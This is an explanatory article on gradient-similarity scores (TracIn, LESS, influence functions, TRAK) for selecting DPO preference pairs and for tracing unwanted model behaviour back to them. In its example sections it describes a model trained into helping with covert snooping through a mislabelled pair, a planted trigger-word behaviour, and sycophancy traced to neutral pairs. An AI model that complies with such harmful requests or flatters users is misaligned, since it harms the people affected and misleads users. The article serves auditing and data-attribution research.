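# Gradient-similarity scores for preference data: selecting training pairs and tracing unwanted behaviour back to them

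## Preference pairs and the question of which ones caused a behaviour

A gradient-similarity score measures how closely the change that one training example would make to a language model's parameters matches the change that would produce a chosen behaviour. Researchers use these scores to pick data for fine-tuning, the further training that turns a general text predictor into an assistant. They can also use them to look for the examples that taught a finished model a particular behaviour. Here the training data are preference data, in which each example is a prompt with two responses, and a person or another model has marked one response as better. Developers use preference data late in training to shape how an assistant behaves, and a single collection can hold hundreds of thousands of pairs, too many for anyone to read.

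### From demonstrations to preference pairs

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. Pre-training on a very large body of text sets the model's parameters. Supervised fine-tuning, or SFT, continues the training on prompts with responses worth imitating. The loss, which is the quantity that training drives down, is the negative log-probability of the response:

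$$\ell_{\text{SFT}}(x,y;\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ the response's token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ the tokens before it, and $\theta$ the parameters. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, an early assistant that OpenAI built from GPT-3. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write such responses and trained on roughly 13,000 prompts.

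A preference pair shows which of two responses people prefer, which a demonstration of one good answer does not. It consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ (for "win" and "lose"). Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank between four and nine responses to each prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. Their labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Some labelling errors are systematic. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, discuss labellers who favour long or flattering answers regardless of quality, and warn that this may make a model sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with users.

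### Reward models and DPO

The older way to train on preference pairs begins with a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number $r(x,y)$. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, links these numbers to the labels. If two responses to the same prompt have rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$, the probability that a labeller prefers the first is

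$$P(\text{first preferred}) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2)$$

where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and a lead of 2 gives about 0.88. Training the reward model means minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ averaged over the pairs, which widens the gap between chosen and rejected responses. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce responses with high reward, under a penalty for drifting away from the SFT model.

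Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the objective of the reinforcement-learning stage: expected reward, minus a constant $\beta$ times a measure of how far the model has moved from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The model that maximises this objective takes the reference model's probability for each response, multiplies it by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, and divides by a total $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

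$$r(x,y) = \beta\,h(x,y) + \beta\log Z(x)$$

where $h(x,y)$ is the log-probability that this best model gives to the response, minus the log-probability that the reference model gives to it. The term $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, which is impractical to compute. But it depends on the prompt alone, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss on the language model itself:

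$$\ell_{\text{DPO}}(x,y_w,y_l;\theta) = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l)\,]\big)$$

$$h_\theta(x,y) = \log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

This is the loss on one pair, and training minimises its average over the dataset. $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to response $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen starting model, normally the SFT model. $h_\theta$ is the difference $h$ from above, computed for the model in training. The expression inside $\sigma$ is the implicit reward margin, which is $\beta$ times how much more training has raised the log-probability of the chosen response than that of the rejected one. Before the first step the two models are identical, so the margin is 0 and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69, for every pair. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training raises the log-probability of the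 chosen response by 3 and lowers that of the rejected response by 2, the margin is $0.1 \times (3 + 2) = 0.5$ and the loss is about 0.47.

A wrong label affects the model more directly under DPO than under the older method, which trains a separate reward model. According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a separate reward model can smooth over noisy labels, whereas a DPO model tends to overfit to its training pairs and is highly sensitive to noise in them.

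### What one example does to the parameters

The gradient of a loss is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter rose slightly. Training moves the parameters the opposite way. In the simplest scheme, a step on a single example $z$ is

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta \ell(z;\theta)$$

where $\nabla_\theta \ell$ is the gradient and $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. So the gradient, with its sign reversed, is the direction in which that one example pushes the model. A preference pair pushes toward its chosen response and away from its rejected one. If two examples push in similar directions, a small step on either lowers the loss on both, and gradient-similarity scores measure this kind of agreement. In practice each step averages the pushes of a whole batch of examples, and the finished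 model is the sum of many such steps, which is why nobody can read off afterwards what any one example contributed.

A full gradient is as large as the model. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, makes it manageable. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze each original weight matrix $W_0$, with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, and train only an addition to it:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

$B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and the rank $r$ is far smaller than $d$ or $k$. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries, while $B$ and $A$ with $r = 8$ have 65,536 in total. $B$ starts at zero, so the model's behaviour is unchanged until training begins. Hu and colleagues report up to 10,000 times fewer trainable parameters for GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. Scoring methods usually compare gradients of these added weights alone.

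### One score, two uses

In an invented preference pair, the prompt asks the model to explain, in no more than fifty words, how to read a partner's private messages without the partner noticing. The chosen response gives a working method in forty words, and the rejected response declines. This label could be unintentional, because a grader focused on the word limit might well prefer the answer that kept to it. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, found real pairs of this kind in the preference data for OLMo 2, an openly published language model.

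Suppose a developer is choosing training data for a new model that should refuse such requests. The developer collects a few examples of good refusals as a target set and scores every available pair against it. Training on the invented pair would make refusals less likely, so it scores low and the developer leaves it out. Finding the pairs that would produce a wanted behaviour is called selection.

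An auditor looks for pairs that have already produced an unwanted behaviour. In this case, the auditor examines the same invented pair after someone has trained a model on it and users have noticed that the model helps with things it used to refuse. The auditor uses the compliant answers as the target set. The pair scores high against that target, so the auditor adds it to a list of suspects.

Selecting preference pairs and tracing unwanted behaviour back to them use the same calculation with different target sets, and the search for bad data came first. Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024) point out that the formula behind *LESS*, their widely used method for selecting instruction data by gradient similarity, had already been used to identify mislabelled examples.

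### What "caused" means

To say that a pair caused a behaviour is to say that the behaviour would have been weaker had the pair been absent or labelled otherwise. Write $B(\mathcal{D})$ for how often a model trained on dataset $\mathcal{D}$ shows the behaviour. The effect of a set of pairs $S$ is then

$$B(\mathcal{D}) - B(\mathcal{D} \setminus S)$$

the drop in the behaviour when someone trains again without $S$. For the other counterfactual, one trains again with the chosen and rejected responses of every pair in $S$ exchanged.

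*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017) made this comparison directly for single examples. An influence function estimates, without retraining, how a trained model would change if one example counted for slightly more or less. For a simple classifier of handwritten digits, the estimates closely matched the results of removing an image and retraining. Language models are a harder case, partly because, as the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) observes, leaving one sample out of millions will generally do little to a model's overall behaviour. If a thousand near-identical pairs all train a model to comply, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, although removing all of them might end the behaviour. For most behaviours of interest, then, the cause is a set of pairs rather than a single pair.

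Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, gives a clean example from reinforcement learning rather than DPO. He planted a behaviour in a small model by giving extra reward to sampled responses that answered one nonsense word with another. Retraining without the responses that had earned the bonus cut the behaviour by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs with different random seeds, while removing the same number of other responses had no effect. The bonus responses were therefore one cause of the behaviour, but not the only one. In the first run, the model still produced the planted word about 65% of the time after the removal, because a short supervised warm-up had already taught the association.

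Removing a preference pair and swapping its labels can give different answers about whether it caused a behaviour. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, used influence functions to rank SFT examples by their predicted effect on abstention, a model's readiness to decline questions that have no reliable answer. They deleted or double-weighted 2.5% of the data, taken from either end of the ranking, and retrained four models. The effects were unstable and sometimes ran opposite to the prediction. Rewriting the responses of the same examples moved abstention strongly in the intended direction, and by more than rewriting randomly chosen examples did. Label swaps call for the same caution, because a swap removes the original training signal and also adds the reverse one, so a large effect may come mostly from the added signal. Removal is therefore the stricter test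 of whether the original label did harm.

### Resemblance is not cause

*Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (2022) points out that an influential example can be understood either as a similar case or as something whose absence would have changed the result. The invented pair invites the first reading because it looks exactly like the behaviour under investigation, and readers will be inclined to blame it. But the pair may have added nothing, because a hundred thousand others may already have made the model less likely to refuse.

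The two readings also give different results when measured. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) compared training passages that state a fact with passages that most change the model's prediction of it. Even in the largest model studied, further training on passages that state the fact raised the fact's probability much less than further training on passages picked by an influence method, many of which do not state the fact.

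Sycophancy is the most awkward case among preference data. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) traces a model's sycophantic agreement to DPO training on pairs that are themselves neutral, so an auditor who searched those pairs for flattery would be looking for the wrong thing. Removing up to 60,000 pairs flagged by an attribution method had only weak effects, though the same method worked well against other behaviours.

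### Why selection can tolerate errors that an audit cannot

Xia and colleagues select 5% of a pool of about 270,000 examples, or about 13,500, and judge the selection by how well the resulting model performs on a set of tasks. They don't have to justify any particular example, because even if a third of them are useless, the rest can still be enough to train the model well.

A score can be useful for choosing training data but unreliable for identifying the pairs that most influenced a behaviour. Suppose, hypothetically, that each pair has a true effect on the behaviour, that the score's correlation with this effect is only 0.3, and that both are normally distributed. The top 5% of pairs by score then have an average true effect about 0.6 standard deviations above the mean, which is a worthwhile gain for data selection. But only about one in seven of these pairs is among the 5% with the largest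 true effects, so an auditor who presented them as the strongest causes would be wrong about most of them.

Scores for single examples are likely to be at least this noisy. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) argues that the effect of one example is spread thinly over an enormous number of parameters, which leaves little signal to detect. Nautiyal measured how often a gradient score ranked a response containing the planted word above another response to the same prompt without it, after correcting for how fluent the responses were. The rates were 49%, 62% and 62.9% in three training runs that differed only in their random seed, compared with 50% for guessing. When he sampled fresh responses from the second model, its rate fell from 62% to 53%. A single run could therefore have suggested either that the method works or that it does no better than chance. The test also measured only whether the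 score could find responses that contained the word, not whether those responses had taught the model to use it.

The two uses also differ in which pairs they should identify. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026), a position paper, notes that the examples that most influenced a model in the past are not necessarily the best ones to train it on next. A model may have learned all it can from a pair early in training, so that pair would be a poor choice for the next round but could still be a cause of the behaviour under audit.

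An auditor can make the weaker claim that several thousand flagged pairs together strengthened the behaviour. Errors on individual pairs then matter less, much as they do in selection, and the auditor can check the claim by retraining without the flagged pairs. However, the flagged pairs will include harmless ones that the auditor cannot identify.

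## How a gradient-similarity score is computed

A gradient-similarity score starts from a prediction about a single training step. Suppose a model with parameters $\theta$ takes one step on a training example $z$. The step changes the parameters, and this changes the loss on some other example $z'$ that represents the behaviour of interest. If $z'$ is a good refusal and its loss falls, the model has become more likely to produce that refusal. For a small step, a first-order Taylor expansion approximates the new loss:

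$$\ell(z';\theta_{\text{new}}) \approx \ell(z';\theta) + \nabla\ell(z';\theta)\cdot(\theta_{\text{new}}-\theta)$$

The dot product multiplies the gradient and the change in the parameters entry by entry and adds up the results. A plain gradient step moves the parameters by $-\eta\nabla\ell(z;\theta)$. Substituting this gives

$$\ell(z';\theta)-\ell(z';\theta_{\text{new}}) \approx \eta\,\nabla\ell(z';\theta)\cdot\nabla\ell(z;\theta)$$

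The target loss therefore falls by roughly the learning rate times the dot product of the two gradients. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a dot product of 5, the loss falls by about 0.05. A negative dot product means that training on $z$ makes the target response less likely.

The expansion leaves out terms that grow with the square of the step, so it is accurate only when steps are small. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, tested it on a digit classifier with 240,000 parameters. They compared the predicted and actual changes in loss on 100 test images at every training step and found a correlation of 0.978. They had lowered the learning rate because the model sometimes failed to converge, and a lower rate makes the approximation more accurate.

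### From one step to a whole training run

The ideal form of TracIn, a method from Garima and colleagues, scores a training example $z$ by adding up the reductions in the loss on a target example $z'$ over every step that uses $z$. If each step uses a single example, the scores of all the training examples add up to the total reduction in the target loss. For example, if that loss drops from 3.0 to 1.0 over the whole run, the scores add up to exactly 2.0.

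Real training does not work this way. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls single-example batches and plain gradient steps unrealistic, since training on one example at a time would be far too slow. For a batch of $b$ examples, TracIn credits each example with $1/b$ of its own dot product, which is legitimate as long as the first-order approximation holds. A second difficulty is that nobody stores the parameters after every step. Developers do save checkpoints, copies of the parameters at intervals, and the practical version of TracIn adds up the dot products at $k$ of these:

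$$\text{TracInCP}(z,z') = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\eta_i\,\nabla\ell(z;\theta_i)\cdot\nabla\ell(z';\theta_i)$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the $i$-th checkpoint and $\eta_i$ is the learning rate around it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cautions that using a few selected checkpoints may make the estimate less accurate.

Garima and colleagues recommend using checkpoints where the loss is falling steadily. They advise against the very beginning of training, where the loss fluctuates, and points after convergence, where gradients are tiny. Different checkpoints also give different information. In an image classifier trained with deliberately wrong labels, the 30th checkpoint exposed more of the mislabelled deer and frogs, and the 150th more of the trucks, probably because the model learned these classes at different times. Scores from the final model alone can be noisy, which is a problem for an auditor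 who has only the released model.

The checkpoint formula also works for an example that the model never trained on. The score then estimates the effect the example would have had if the model had trained on it at each checkpoint. Data selection relies on this estimate because most candidates have not yet been in any training run.

Garima and colleagues tested how well TracIn finds wrong labels. They changed 10% of the labels in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, to the most plausible wrong class and trained a classifier on the result. Then they scored each training image against itself and ranked the images by that score. A mislabelled image tends to score high because it is an outlier, which the model can fit only by learning that image in particular. The top 20% of TracIn's ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, compared with less than half for two rival methods. Because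 the test uses no target set, it shows only that gradients can be used to find unusual examples, which is easier than finding the examples behind a particular behaviour.

### LESS, step by step

LESS adapts the TracIn sum to the fine-tuning of language models. Xia and colleagues designed it for instruction data, where each prompt has a single good response. The score needs checkpoints from a training run, but the developer needs the score to choose the data for that run. LESS therefore starts by training the model on a random 5% of the pool for four epochs (complete passes through the sample) and saving a checkpoint after each epoch. This warm-up uses LoRA, the low-rank weight additions described earlier. For Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, there are 135 million LoRA weights, and LESS computes all later gradients for these weights only.

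The second step replaces the candidate's gradient with the update that the optimizer would actually make. Fine-tuning normally uses Adam, an optimizer that keeps two running averages for every parameter: $m$ for recent gradients and $v$ for their squares. If $g$ is the candidate's gradient at a checkpoint, the Adam update is, apart from a correction factor for early steps,

$$\Gamma(z) = \frac{m'}{\sqrt{v'+\epsilon}},\qquad m'=\beta_1 m+(1-\beta_1)g,\qquad v'=\beta_2 v+(1-\beta_2)g^2$$

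with all operations applied entry by entry. The constants $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set how slowly the averages change, and $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The division shrinks the movement of parameters whose gradients are usually large. On the target side LESS keeps the plain gradient, because the model takes no step on the target examples.

The formula gives nearly identical updates to candidates with very small gradients, whatever their content. This is because the old average $m$ is the same for every candidate and, with the common setting $\beta_1 = 0.9$, has nine times the weight of the new gradient.

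The third step compresses each vector of 135 million numbers to 8,192. LESS multiplies the vector by a random matrix whose entries are all $+1$ or $-1$, so each output is a sum of the original entries with random signs. When two vectors go through the same matrix, the product of each pair of matching outputs is a rough estimate of the vectors' dot product. In that product, terms from the same original position keep their true sign, while terms from different positions have random signs and cancel on average. Averaging the 8,192 estimates gives a fairly precise result. The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma (1984) guarantees that, with high probability, a projection of this kind approximately preserves the geometry of a collection of vectors. The number of dimensions it needs grows only with the logarithm of the size of the collection and does not depend on the original number of dimensions.

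For two vectors whose true cosine is near zero, the typical error is about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{8192}} \approx 0.011$$

and it shrinks as the cosine approaches 1 or $-1$. An error of this size matters mainly for fine distinctions. If the errors are independent, two candidates whose true cosines differ by 0.005 will swap places at a given checkpoint more than one time in three. In a pool of 270,000 candidates, the largest errors will be around 0.05. An auditor who plans to read only the top few dozen examples should therefore project those gradients again with a new random matrix, to see whether their scores hold up.

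### Why LESS uses the cosine

The fourth step divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors, which gives the cosine of the angle between them. Xia and colleagues made this change because the dot product favoured short responses. They define an example's loss as the average over the tokens of its response, so its gradient is also an average of token gradients. These point in partly different directions, so they cancel more as more of them are averaged. If each token gradient were a shared component plus independent noise, the noise in the average would shrink with the square root of the number of tokens. A 4-token response would then have five times as much noise as a 100-token response, which would make its gradient larger. Xia and colleagues doubt that the noise is independent, since the tokens of one text are related, but they did find that longer responses had smaller gradients.

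Examples chosen by dot product averaged between 11 and 20 tokens, depending on the target task, compared with 105 for random examples. On two of the three tasks, they produced a worse model than random examples did. Examples chosen by cosine averaged 15, 44 and 101 tokens, and performance improved on all three tasks. The 15-token average was for MMLU, a multiple-choice test where short responses may be suitable.

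However, the cosine measures only how closely the two gradients' directions agree, so it discards their magnitudes, which an auditor might want. The dot product includes the magnitudes and estimates how much the target loss would fall. An example that the model already fits has a small gradient and barely moves the parameters, but its cosine can be as high as that of an example that moved them a lot.

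The last step combines the target examples. A target set can have several subtasks, such as the 57 subjects of MMLU with five examples each. LESS averages the gradient features within each subtask, computes the candidate's score against each average, and keeps the highest:

$$s(z)=\max_j\ \sum_{i=1}^{4}\bar\eta_i\,\cos\big(\bar g_{j,i},\,\Gamma_i(z)\big)$$

where $\bar g_{j,i}$ is the average target feature of subtask $j$ at checkpoint $i$, $\Gamma_i(z)$ is the candidate's projected Adam update there, and $\bar\eta_i$ is the average learning rate in that epoch. Taking the maximum keeps an example that helps with a single subject even if it does nothing for the other 56. The developer then selects the highest-scoring 5% of the pool.

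### A worked example

Suppose a model has only three parameters, the target set has one subtask, and training saved two checkpoints with relative learning rates of 0.6 and 0.4. The target gradient is (2, 1, 2) at the first checkpoint and (1, 2, 2) at the second. This example omits the Adam correction and the projection.

| Candidate | Gradients at checkpoints 1 and 2 | Dot products | Cosines | Weighted dot product | Weighted cosine |
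|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, a long answer | (2, 2, 1) and (0, 3, 4) | 8 and 14 | 0.89 and 0.93 | 10.4 | 0.91 |
| B, a very short answer | (12, 4, −3) and (12, 3, −4) | 22 and 10 | 0.56 and 0.26 | 17.2 | 0.44 |
| C, a changeable case | (−2, −2, 1) and (1, 2, 2) | −4 and 9 | −0.44 and 1.00 | 1.2 | 0.13 |

For candidate A at the first checkpoint, the dot product is $2\times2+1\times2+2\times1=8$. Both vectors have length 3, so the cosine is $8/9$, or 0.89. The weighted cosine is $0.6\times0.89+0.4\times0.93=0.91$.

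The dot product ranks B first because B's gradients are 13 units long, even though they point in a rather different direction from the target. The cosine ranks A first. Candidate C shows why one checkpoint is not enough. Its gradient matches the target exactly at the second checkpoint, so a score based on that checkpoint alone would rank it above A. But at the first checkpoint, a step on C would have raised the target loss, and C ranks last when both checkpoints are included.

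### What LESS achieved in 2024

Xia and colleagues tested LESS on three benchmarks: MMLU, which covers academic and professional knowledge; TyDiQA, which has questions about short passages in several languages; and BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The results for Llama-2-7B follow, with those for the random and selected subsets averaged over three runs.

| Training data | MMLU | TyDiQA | BBH |
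|---|---|---|---|
| Random 5% | 46.5 | 52.7 | 38.9 |
| 5% selected by LESS | 50.2 | 56.2 | 41.5 |
| All 270,000 examples | 51.6 | 54.0 | 43.2 |

The selected 5% beat a random 5% on every benchmark, by 2.6 to 3.7 points, but beat the full dataset only on TyDiQA. The better-known claim that 5% of the data often outperforms all of it rests more on the results for Mistral-7B, where the selected subset beat the full dataset on all three benchmarks. On MMLU, however, Mistral-7B scored 62.4 before any fine-tuning and 61.8 after training on the selected data, so selection limited the damage from fine-tuning but did not improve the model.

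The examples LESS selected shared more with the targets than surface features. For a Bengali question-answering target, it chose an English example that also required taking the answer from a given passage. A word-matching method and a method based on the model's internal representations both chose Bengali texts from unrelated tasks, such as detecting hate speech. Xia and colleagues also looked through candidates with negative scores, but found no obvious pattern to explain why these should hurt the target task. An auditor who relies on reading the examples may have the same difficulty.

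### Which steps matter

Xia and colleagues also tested LESS with single steps removed or changed. The scores below are averages over the three benchmarks for Llama-2-7B trained on 5% of the data.

| Version of the method | Data used for warm-up | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | none | 46.0 |
| No warm-up, plain gradients | none | 46.2 |
| One checkpoint | 5% | 47.8 |
| Standard LESS, four checkpoints | 5% | 49.3 |
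| Adam scores | 100% | 50.5 |
| Plain-gradient (SGD) scores | 100% | 49.7 |
| Projection to 1,024 numbers, one run | 100% | 48.4 |
| Projection to 8,192 numbers, one run | 100% | 49.7 |

Warm-up made the largest difference. Without it, the scores were barely better than random selection, and gradients from Meta's ready-made chat version of the model did no better. The comparison is slightly unfair because a model without warm-up has no Adam averages, so its scores had to use plain gradients. But using plain gradients after a full warm-up lowered the result by only 0.8 points, so the lack of Adam averages probably explains little of the failure. It seems more likely that gradients change a great deal at the start of fine-tuning, so gradients taken before then are a poor match for those at later steps.

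The smaller differences are less reliable. The Adam scores with full warm-up and the 8,192-number projection are nominally the same configuration, but one averages 50.5 and the other 49.7. The advantage of Adam scores over plain gradients is no larger than that gap, and plain gradients did slightly better on TyDiQA. Projections to 2,048 and 4,096 numbers averaged 48.8 and 49.2, between the results for the two projection sizes in the table. This steady rise is expected if larger projections have less error, although each figure comes from a single run.

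Scores computed with one model did not always select useful data for another. Data selected using Llama-2-7B also improved Mistral-7B, and on TyDiQA it did so slightly more than data selected using Mistral-7B itself. In the openly published Pythia family, data selected using a 1-billion-parameter model raised the 12-billion-parameter model to 32.6 on TyDiQA, against 14.9 for random data. But when three Pythia models were used to select data for Llama-2-7B, it scored 48.7, 53.0 and 51.7, against 52.7 for random selection. These were single runs on one benchmark, but an auditor still has reason to compute scores on the model under investigation, or at least on a close relative.

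### What it costs

Computing the gradient features for 270,000 examples took 48 hours on a single A100, a data-centre graphics processor. The features occupied 17.7 gigabytes, with 8,192 numbers per example at each of four checkpoints and two bytes per number. Without the projection, the LoRA gradients of the same examples would fill about 290 terabytes. Once the features exist, scoring the whole pool against a new target set takes less than a minute. A developer can therefore compute the gradients once and reuse them to try many targets, and an auditor can reuse them to check many suspected behaviours.

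### Influence functions and TRAK

Influence functions describe the end of training instead of single steps. Suppose training has converged to parameters $\theta^*$, and someone raises the weight of example $z$ in the training loss by a tiny amount and lets the parameters settle again. The loss on $z'$ then falls at a rate proportional to

$$I(z,z')=\nabla\ell(z';\theta^*)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z;\theta^*)$$

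where $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Without $H^{-1}$, this would be the TracIn dot product at the final checkpoint. The Hessian measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Where it curves sharply, the rest of the training data pulls the parameters back after a small push, so the inverse gives such directions less weight: a push along a direction with curvature 100 counts a hundredth as much as the same push along a direction with curvature 1. Xia and colleagues acknowledge the resulting difference from their own score, which supports "what if" reasoning about one optimization step at a time, while influence functions address the omission of an example from the whole of training. An auditor needs the second kind of answer. Unfortunately, the Hessian of 135 million LoRA weights would have about $1.8\times10^{16}$ entries, so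 in practice one has to approximate it, and the derivation assumes a convergence that large models rarely reach.

TRAK (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023), introduced for classifiers and other models, lies between the two approaches. It treats the trained model as linear in its parameters, which reduces the problem to logistic regression on projected gradients, where a standard formula gives the effect of leaving out one example. In simplified form, the score is $\phi(z')^{\top}(\Phi^{\top}\Phi)^{-1}\phi(z)\,(1-p_z)$, where $\phi$ is the projected gradient of the model's output, $\Phi$ stacks these gradients for all training examples, and $p_z$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer for $z$. The middle factor, which plain gradient similarity lacks, plays the role of $H^{-1}$ and discounts directions that many training examples share. TRAK then averages its estimates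 over several models, each trained on a random part of the data, to reduce the effects of chance in training. Park and colleagues retrained models on 100 random halves of the training data and measured how well the summed scores predicted each retrained model's outputs. TRAK predicted them much better than TracIn or influence functions did, and about as well as a method that needs more than a hundred times the computation. These results show that plain gradient similarity can be weak at predicting the results of retraining, even on small models. The tests used image classifiers and BERT, a small language model trained to classify text, so they do not settle which method is best for a chat model.

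### The 2026 re-examination

LESS combines a way of representing each example with a way of picking examples once their similarities are known. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues, 2026) tested the two separately. It compared the gradient features of LESS with two representations that take less compute. One is an average of the language model's hidden states (the internal vectors it computes for each token), with more weight on later tokens. The other comes from a separate sentence encoder. Most experiments trained Llama-2-7B on examples from a pool of about 198,000 and evaluated it on five benchmarks.

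In the most informative experiment, the researchers sorted the pool by similarity to the target set and split it into ten equal groups. They trained one model on 500 examples from each group and measured its loss on the target examples. With gradient features, the loss rose steadily from the most similar group to the least similar on all five benchmarks. The same pattern held within the most similar group when the researchers split it into ten again. Hidden-state and encoder features showed weak or inconsistent trends, and the least similar group sometimes gave the lowest loss. These results are good evidence that gradient-similarity scores predict how training changes the target loss, which is the quantity TracIn derives them from, at least for groups of several hundred examples. However, the researchers added examples to a base model, whereas an audit is about removing examples from a much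 larger training set.

Lower target loss did not always bring better answers. Models trained on the group ranked most similar by encoder features had much higher target loss than those trained on the group ranked most similar by gradient features, yet they scored higher on four of the five benchmarks. Xia and colleagues had already warned that a lower loss does not guarantee higher accuracy when a task requires long responses. Gradient features did better when Nayak and colleagues compared selections of between 500 and 10,000 examples, giving the best results on BBH, TyDiQA and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Hidden states were best on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and random selection was competitive on a programming benchmark once the selections were large. Selections made with gradient features still contained shorter examples than those made with the other two representations,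 so the cosine had not removed every difference in length.

Nayak and colleagues tested a version of LESS's selection rule that scores each candidate by its maximum similarity to any target example and takes the highest-scoring candidates overall. It lagged behind other rules on three of the five benchmarks, and they suspect that it fills the selection with examples close to only a few of the targets. Round-robin selection, which takes the nearest remaining candidate to each target example in turn until the selection is full, tended to do best for small selections. For larger ones, methods based on optimal transport did better; these spread the selection across the target set by minimising the total distance between the two. The comparison is not an exact test of LESS, which averages within subtasks, because the researchers treated every target example separately. It still suggests that an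 auditor with a varied target set should look at the top candidates for each target example, since a single combined list may represent only some of them.

Nayak and colleagues also revisited using small models to compute the scores. Two models with 135 million parameters selected data for Llama-2-7B that matched or beat random selection on every benchmark, and sometimes beat the data Llama-2-7B selected for itself. Pythia-160M, which is about the same size, often did no better than random. The amount of pre-training text did not explain which small models worked.

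Some of these advantages disappeared with newer data. When the researchers switched to 200,000 examples from Dolci Instruct, a more recent fine-tuning collection, gradient similarity still tracked the target loss. But hidden-state and encoder features often matched or beat gradient features on BBH, GSM8K and the programming benchmark, although gradient features were still better on TyDiQA. No selection rule was consistently best. Newer base models also weakened the case for selection. With the original pool, Qwen3 4B, a 2025 model from Alibaba, did better on MMLU-Pro without fine-tuning than after training on any of the selected subsets.

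## What changes when the example is a preference pair

LESS takes the gradient of a loss on a single response. The loss on a preference pair depends on two responses and on the reference model. These differences change how wrong labels, long responses and the progress of training affect a gradient-similarity score.

### The gradient of the DPO loss

The DPO loss on one pair is $-\log\sigma(M)$, where $M$ is the implicit reward margin. A small increase in the margin lowers the loss at a rate of $\sigma(-M)$. The reference model is frozen, so the margin changes only through the log-probabilities that the model in training gives to the two responses. The chain rule then gives

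$$\nabla_\theta\,\ell_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-M)\,(g_w - g_l)$$

$$g_w=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x),\qquad g_l=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$$

A plain gradient step moves the parameters along $g_w - g_l$, toward the chosen response and away from the rejected one. The positive scalar $\beta\sigma(-M)$ is the pair's weight. It is $\beta/2$ when the margin is 0, approaches $\beta$ when the margin is very negative, and approaches 0 when the margin is large and positive. Rafailov and colleagues found that training without the $\sigma(-M)$ part of the weight could make a language model degenerate. The reference model affects only the weight, so an auditor who does not have it can still compute the direction of the step.

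Suppose the target is a single response, and $t$ is the gradient of its log-probability. By the first-order formula behind TracIn, a step on the pair lowers the target loss by about

$$\eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-M)\,(g_w\cdot t - g_l\cdot t)$$

A pair can therefore score high because its chosen response pushes toward the target, or because its rejected response pushes away from it. For example, if a model has three parameters, with $g_w = (-1, 8, -2)$, $g_l = (-5, 8, -5)$ and $t = (2, 1, 2)$, then $g_w\cdot t$ is 2 and $g_l\cdot t$ is $-12$. The pair's score is the difference, 14, and 12 of that comes from the rejected response. An auditor who read only the chosen response might not see why this pair ranks high.

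Training on a pair doesn't even guarantee that its chosen response becomes more likely. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, worked out what one small step does to each response:

$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) \approx C\,(\|g_w\|^2 - g_w\cdot g_l)$$

$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x) \approx C\,(g_w\cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2)$$

where $C$ is the learning rate times the weight. The margin always grows, but if the dot product $g_w\cdot g_l$ is larger than $\|g_w\|^2$, the chosen response becomes less likely. In the example, $\|g_w\|^2$ is 69, $g_w\cdot g_l$ is 79 and $\|g_l\|^2$ is 114. With $\beta = 0.1$, a margin of 0 and a learning rate of 0.1, the log-probability of the chosen response falls by 0.05 and that of the rejected response by 0.175. Yuan and colleagues often observed this pattern in practice, because the rejected response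 tends to have the larger gradient.

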